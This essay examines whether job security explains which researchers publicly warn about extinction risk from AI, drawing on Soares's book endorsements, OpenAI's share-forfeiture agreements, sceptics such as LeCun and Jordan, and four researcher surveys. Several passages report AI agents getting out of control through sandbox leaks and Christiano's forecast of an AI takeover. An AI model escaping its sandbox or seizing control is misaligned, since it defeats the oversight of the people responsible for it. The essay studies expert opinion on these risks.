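Soares describes a dinner at which he encouraged the guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear materials. The guests had held back to protect themselves from a bad reaction, but the official described being much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought the process could start within three years.

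He also reports how people responded when he and Yudkowsky asked for endorsements of the book. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. They also approached people they knew only through distant connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry, and most of that group gave solid endorsements.

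Most people who work in AI declined to comment on the book, and so did most elected officials. Some members of Congress praised it privately but would not do so in public. Soares mentions this, but he bases his conclusion that people are ready to hear blunt warnings mainly on those who did comment publicly.

The pattern of refusals fits the career-concerns argument fairly well. Bernanke is a retired head of the US central bank with a Nobel Prize in economics, and AI researchers cannot hurt his career. People who work in AI depend on one another for jobs and invitations, and politicians depend on voters and party colleagues. Soares found the most public support among people whom the likely critics could not hurt. AI researchers may also have declined because they thought the book was wrong, and anyone may have declined because they were busy. Those reasons explain the legislators' refusals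 less well, since they had read enough of the book to praise it privately. Their praise may have been mere politeness, but if they meant it, the career-concerns argument predicts that they would decline to say so publicly.

Soares's record of the requests is also incomplete. He says the table he and Yudkowsky kept of their attempts "devolved into chaos". He was promoting the book when he wrote. Because he never had a mainstream AI career to lose, his experience is a poor guide to how bluntness would affect someone who has one.

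He also advises speakers to point out that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most-cited researchers share their concern. Nobody could have said this in 2014. If a junior researcher can now speak without looking foolish, that is partly because Hinton and Bengio spoke first. A friend of Soares who had helped draft a California AI bill argued similarly that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

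His evidence is about ridicule, and doesn't show that employers won't punish people who speak out. Speaking confidently may persuade a senator, but it wouldn't have stopped Kokotajlo's employer from taking his shares.

### An expensive choice or an impossible one

Almost everyone named in these cases spoke anyway. The cases therefore can't show directly that insecurity silences people, since anyone it had completely silenced would be missing from them. They do show that people could lose a lot by speaking.

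In a large group, however, a high cost will silence some people. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 worried employees each stand to lose $1.7 million by criticizing their employer, and that the most they would give up to do it is spread evenly between nothing and $5 million. About 34 would keep quiet, or about 17 if they thought they had only a 50% chance of losing the money. The public hears only from those who speak, and could easily conclude that the cost deters nobody.

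The OpenAI agreements come closest to showing that a threat kept people silent, because former employees said nothing while it stood and several spoke soon after it was lifted. The anonymous signatures show a milder effect, since those people still warned, but without giving their names or most of the details.

But those agreements punished criticism of OpenAI. A former employee who had signed one could probably still say that advanced AI, whoever built it, might kill everybody, as Russell said in 2014 and Hinton told CBS in 2023. None of the dismissals followed such a general warning by an academic. A doctoral student in 2014 had no shares to forfeit and no company product to criticize. If she kept quiet, it was because she feared what her colleagues would think, expected nobody to listen, or wasn't worried.

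## Whether senior researchers as a group are more worried

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is about as secure as an AI researcher can be. In October 2026, at 66, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If security or eminence led people to believe in catastrophic AI risk, LeCun should believe in it too.

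### Secure researchers who disagree

LeCun was speaking after several incidents in which AI agents had got out of control. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the closed-off environments where companies test AI. So he saw the incidents as evidence of poor engineering, while others saw them as a sign of worse to come.

He gave a fuller argument in Seoul later that month, which the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction. Outside mathematics and software, he said, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, and developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many separate areas,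 so he thinks no system could suddenly become powerful enough to rule people.

Much of his disagreement with Hinton depends on that last claim. If AI improves gradually, its failures should start small, and engineers can correct them as they did with aircraft. Hinton thinks copies of a digital network can pool everything they learn, which is a reason to expect faster and less predictable progress.

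LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, and he argues that robots will need an entirely new kind of AI that predicts what to do next, as people do. He benefits commercially if investors think language models are limited and if governments don't slow AI development. But he was just as dismissive of the danger when he worked for Meta, which was building language models.

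Michael I. Jordan is a better comparison. He is 70, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, where Russell also teaches, and the journal *Science* once described him as the most influential computer scientist. He now works full-time at Inria, a French public research institute. In an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind occasional discussion of far-fetched ideas, but thinks it very harmful when they dominate public debate.

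Jordan has no obvious product to defend. He studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon and Russell studies how to control it, so each man's research looks more important if he is right. They had similar jobs at the same university and came to opposite conclusions.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, is a more moderate sceptic. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he rejected the suggestion by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, that humanity might be gone in five years. He also wrote that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, and that attention to doomsday stories has made matters worse. He publishes a newsletter and has criticized deep learning for years, so he too has a reputation to maintain, though as a sceptic.

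Security may explain why Russell, Bengio and Hinton spoke openly about their worries, but it can't explain why they were worried, since LeCun and Jordan were equally secure and openly said the opposite.

In 2014 the sceptics' frankness was no sign of independence, because most of the profession agreed with them and they didn't need tenure to dismiss talk of extinction as silly. By the autumn of 2026 that had changed, at least in the press. Cerf writes that alarm had become the dominant view in Silicon Valley within a few weeks. If the career-concerns account is right, the first people to challenge a new orthodoxy will have little to lose, and LeCun, Jordan and Marcus fit that description. But all three had held their opinions for years, and newspapers are as likely to seek out a famous sceptic as a famous pessimist.

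### How a survey could separate reputation from belief

A few well-known examples can't show whether senior researchers as a group worry more than junior ones. Anonymous surveys are better suited to this, because nobody can punish a researcher for an answer they can't trace. The comparison should measure both how worried people at each career stage are in private and how often they warn in public, since senior researchers could give most of the public warnings without being more worried than their junior colleagues.

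| What anonymous surveys find | Most likely reason that seniors speak more |
|---|---|
| Juniors are as worried as seniors | Juniors fear for their reputations, or expect nobody to listen |
| Juniors are more worried than seniors | The same, but the effect is stronger |
| Seniors are more worried than juniors | They believe the danger is greater |

The last row is less certain than it looks, because a career can also stop people from becoming worried in the first place, as Bengio's account of his own delay suggests.

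Four surveys of researchers' views on the danger are large enough to be useful here. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the AI Impacts survey, asked people who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey by University College London (UCL). The smallest, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts.

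| Survey | When, and how many people | What it asked | Result | Answers by career stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022; 327 | Is it plausible that AI decisions will cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed | Correlations only |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | October 2023; 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this question | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power? | Median 5%, mean 16% | Not in the 2024 paper |
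| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024; 4,260 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk | Not in the paper |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Published February 2025; 111 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed | By career, for a different question |

None of them gives a simple comparison of how worried senior and junior researchers are, but some of the results limit how much the two groups could differ.

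### What the AI Impacts survey can show

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares estimates of the chance of extinction by region, by employer and by how much respondents had thought about the subject. It uses citations and years in the field only to compare forecasts of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and neither made a significant difference. Bengio and Hinton became alarmed largely because they came to expect powerful AI sooner. In the autumn of 2023, highly cited and experienced researchers as a group did not expect it sooner than their colleagues did.

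The survey also shows that junior researchers worry in private. The typical respondent had spent only five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest. Overall, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave extinction-level outcomes at least a one-in-ten chance. If those respondents all came from the more experienced half, they would have to make up about three-quarters of that half to produce the lowest figure, and even the entire half would be too few to produce the highest.

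A small gap between seniors and juniors would be hard to interpret because the estimates are not very stable. One random group of respondents gave a median chance of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction. Another group gave a median chance of 10 per cent that AI would do so because people could not control it. The second question covers fewer ways for humanity to die out, so its median should have been lower.

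The median was 10 per cent among respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5 per cent among those who had studied in North America or Europe. The gap was nearly as large between respondents who had thought a lot about the problem, whose median was 9 per cent, and those who had thought little about it, whose median was 5 per cent. The paper also reports that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot, and 34 per cent of those who had thought little, gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. Those figures can't both be right if, as another table in the paper reports, the median answer to the same question was 5 per cent in both groups.

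Worried people may think about the subject more. But the 2025 survey found a similar pattern: the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. If studying the subject does make people more worried, job security might matter because it gives researchers time to study, rather than the courage to speak. Bengio was free to spend the spring and summer of 2023 reading about a problem outside his field, which a doctoral student with a thesis to finish usually can't do.

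The survey's median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 per cent in both universities and industry, which gives little support to the idea that an employer's interests shape beliefs about extinction. Where researchers work seems to affect their opinions on other subjects more. Michael and colleagues found that 82 per cent of academics thought private firms had too much influence on NLP, compared with 58 per cent of researchers in industry.

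### What the other surveys can show

In the NLP survey, 41 per cent of respondents were faculty or senior managers and 33 per cent were doctoral students, so there were enough senior people for a useful comparison. Michael and colleagues measured the correlation between each personal characteristic and each answer, and concluded that none was strong. The ten strongest correlations they list include ones for gender, country, employer and minority status, but none for career stage. The weakest of the ten is 0.19, so the correlation between career stage and answers to the question about catastrophe can't be stronger than that.

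In a group like this, a correlation of 0.19 would mean a gap of a little under 20 percentage points, such as 47 per cent of professors and managers agreeing and 28 per cent of everybody else. The survey therefore rules out the possibility that nearly all the worried people were senior, but it doesn't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

The survey does report that women and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority were more likely to find such a catastrophe plausible, at 46 and 53 per cent respectively. This doesn't fit the idea that privileged researchers worry most. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups are more pessimistic because technology has already harmed people like them disproportionately. These figures don't compare career stages, but they do show that people can be more worried in private than a list of famous speakers would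 suggest.

The UCL survey appears to contradict the others. Only 3 per cent of its respondents named existential risk as their main worry, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control, the difficulty of making AI do what people want. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation all ranked higher. Karanam, who worked on the survey, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most researchers worry more about other things.

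That is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and that false information is nearly certain could reasonably name false information as the bigger worry. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating AI researchers as especially able to predict catastrophe. Their own question avoids that problem, but if someone thinks about extinction every day and worries slightly more about unemployment, it counts them as not worried about extinction at all.

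O'Donovan and colleagues compared the answers by gender, employer and several attitudes, but not by age or rank. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) was inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't.

The remaining survey breaks down by career when people want AGI to be built. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces the chart, with possible answers ranging from "never" to as fast as possible. The chart doesn't show whether senior researchers are more worried, because it groups people by line of work rather than seniority and doesn't measure how likely they think catastrophe is.

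Together, the surveys show no sign that senior researchers are much more worried than junior ones. There could still be a moderate difference, but if only senior researchers were worried, at least one of the surveys would have shown it.

### Private worry before and after ChatGPT

If researchers had kept quiet to protect their reputations, public warnings could have increased sharply once the subject became respectable, even if nobody had changed their mind. The AI Impacts team ran nearly the same survey in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all came between the two surveys.

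| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI, median | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of extinction from AI, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance of extinction because people can't control AI, median | 10% | 10% |
| Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |

Researchers' private estimates of the danger hardly moved, and by one measure they fell, while thousands of people began to warn about it in public. This would be expected if many had already been worried and were waiting until it was safe to say so. The comparison is weakened by the fact that only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022. The second survey also drew on more conferences, although researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest.

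Another possible explanation is that people had come to expect highly capable AI 13 years sooner, as the last row of the table shows. A 5 per cent chance of extinction is more urgent if extinction may come in middle age than if it may come after retirement, so somebody could start warning without raising that estimate. The pause letter also made speaking out easier, since signing it took much less effort than writing an article.

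Michael and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that many researchers are hiding worries about AI risk. They asked NLP researchers to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. When people hide an opinion, their colleagues should underestimate how common it is. This seems to have happened with criticism of the field. 67 per cent thought most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that the critics may have been reluctant to speak in public.

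Opinions about AGI showed no such gap. In the spring of 2022, 58 per cent of respondents thought that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and their colleagues also guessed a near-even split. So even before ChatGPT, a researcher in that field who took AGI seriously had no reason to feel alone. Fear of ridicule therefore explains silence in 2022 less well than silence in 2014, though caring about AGI is milder than telling a newspaper that it might kill everybody.

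### Who warns in 2026

The best-known warning of late 2026 came from someone younger than Russell, Bengio or Hinton were when they gave theirs. Paul Christiano, who is in his thirties, gave that November's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that Hinton hosts. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

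He put the risk of a takeover in the following year at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

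Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he gave Patel his views as a private citizen. Two years earlier, OpenAI was still threatening former employees with the loss of their shares to stop them from criticizing it. A board member probably has more freedom than an employee, but his case shows that by 2026 a person could call for a halt to a company's central research while helping to oversee the company.

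Christiano may also have had little to fear for his reputation. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, notes that he led OpenAI's research on alignment and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the same problem. He also ran safety work at a US government institute. Almost no such jobs existed in 2014, when a junior researcher had to risk a career to warn about catastrophe. Christiano built his career on trying to prevent one, and many of the colleagues whose opinion matters most to him share his concern.

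Hinton's reputation still helped the younger speaker to be heard. Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton "handed the microphone" to him, and the lectures carry Hinton's name. Younger speakers can now get some of the attention that used to go only to eminent people, but an introduction from one of them helps.

Heads of AI companies have warned too, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to 박, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed worries about losing control of AI, which led to talk in 2026 of slowing its development. These men are rich and famous, but they depend on investors, so the research on hedge fund managers suggests they would be cautious. Perhaps warnings don't frighten investors, who may take them mainly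 as a sign that the product is powerful. LeCun, though, seems to think Amodei is sincere, since he called him "deluded".

Coxon was the least established of the prominent speakers. Jordan told Cerf that young people who resign know they will attract attention, enjoy feeling virtuous and only pretend to give up money, because they already have their stock options. If he is right, warning has become a way for a young person to gain status. He is wrong about the money in Coxon's case, since Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have begun to vest. Coxon did become famous, which supports Jordan's point about attention, but Marcus reports that people also spread lies about Coxon's career and tried to destroy his character.

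The range of people warning about AI risk has therefore broadened since 2014, much as the career-concerns account predicts for an opinion that is becoming respectable. The company heads fit this prediction less well because they were neither young nor obscure when they began warning. Younger people with little standing in the profession had been warning since the early 2000s, so the change was partly in whose warnings received attention.

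AI has also advanced, which would make people of every rank more worried and produce a similar mix. Christiano's warning depends on how soon he expects AI to surpass people, and he could hardly have given the same dates in 2014. Even LeCun, who says that AI only repeats what people know, now makes an exception for mathematics and software. An anonymous survey could distinguish the two explanations. Private worry should have risen among juniors and seniors alike if progress is the cause, but stayed about where it was in 2023 if respectability is. All four surveys predate the events of 2026, so they can't show which happened.
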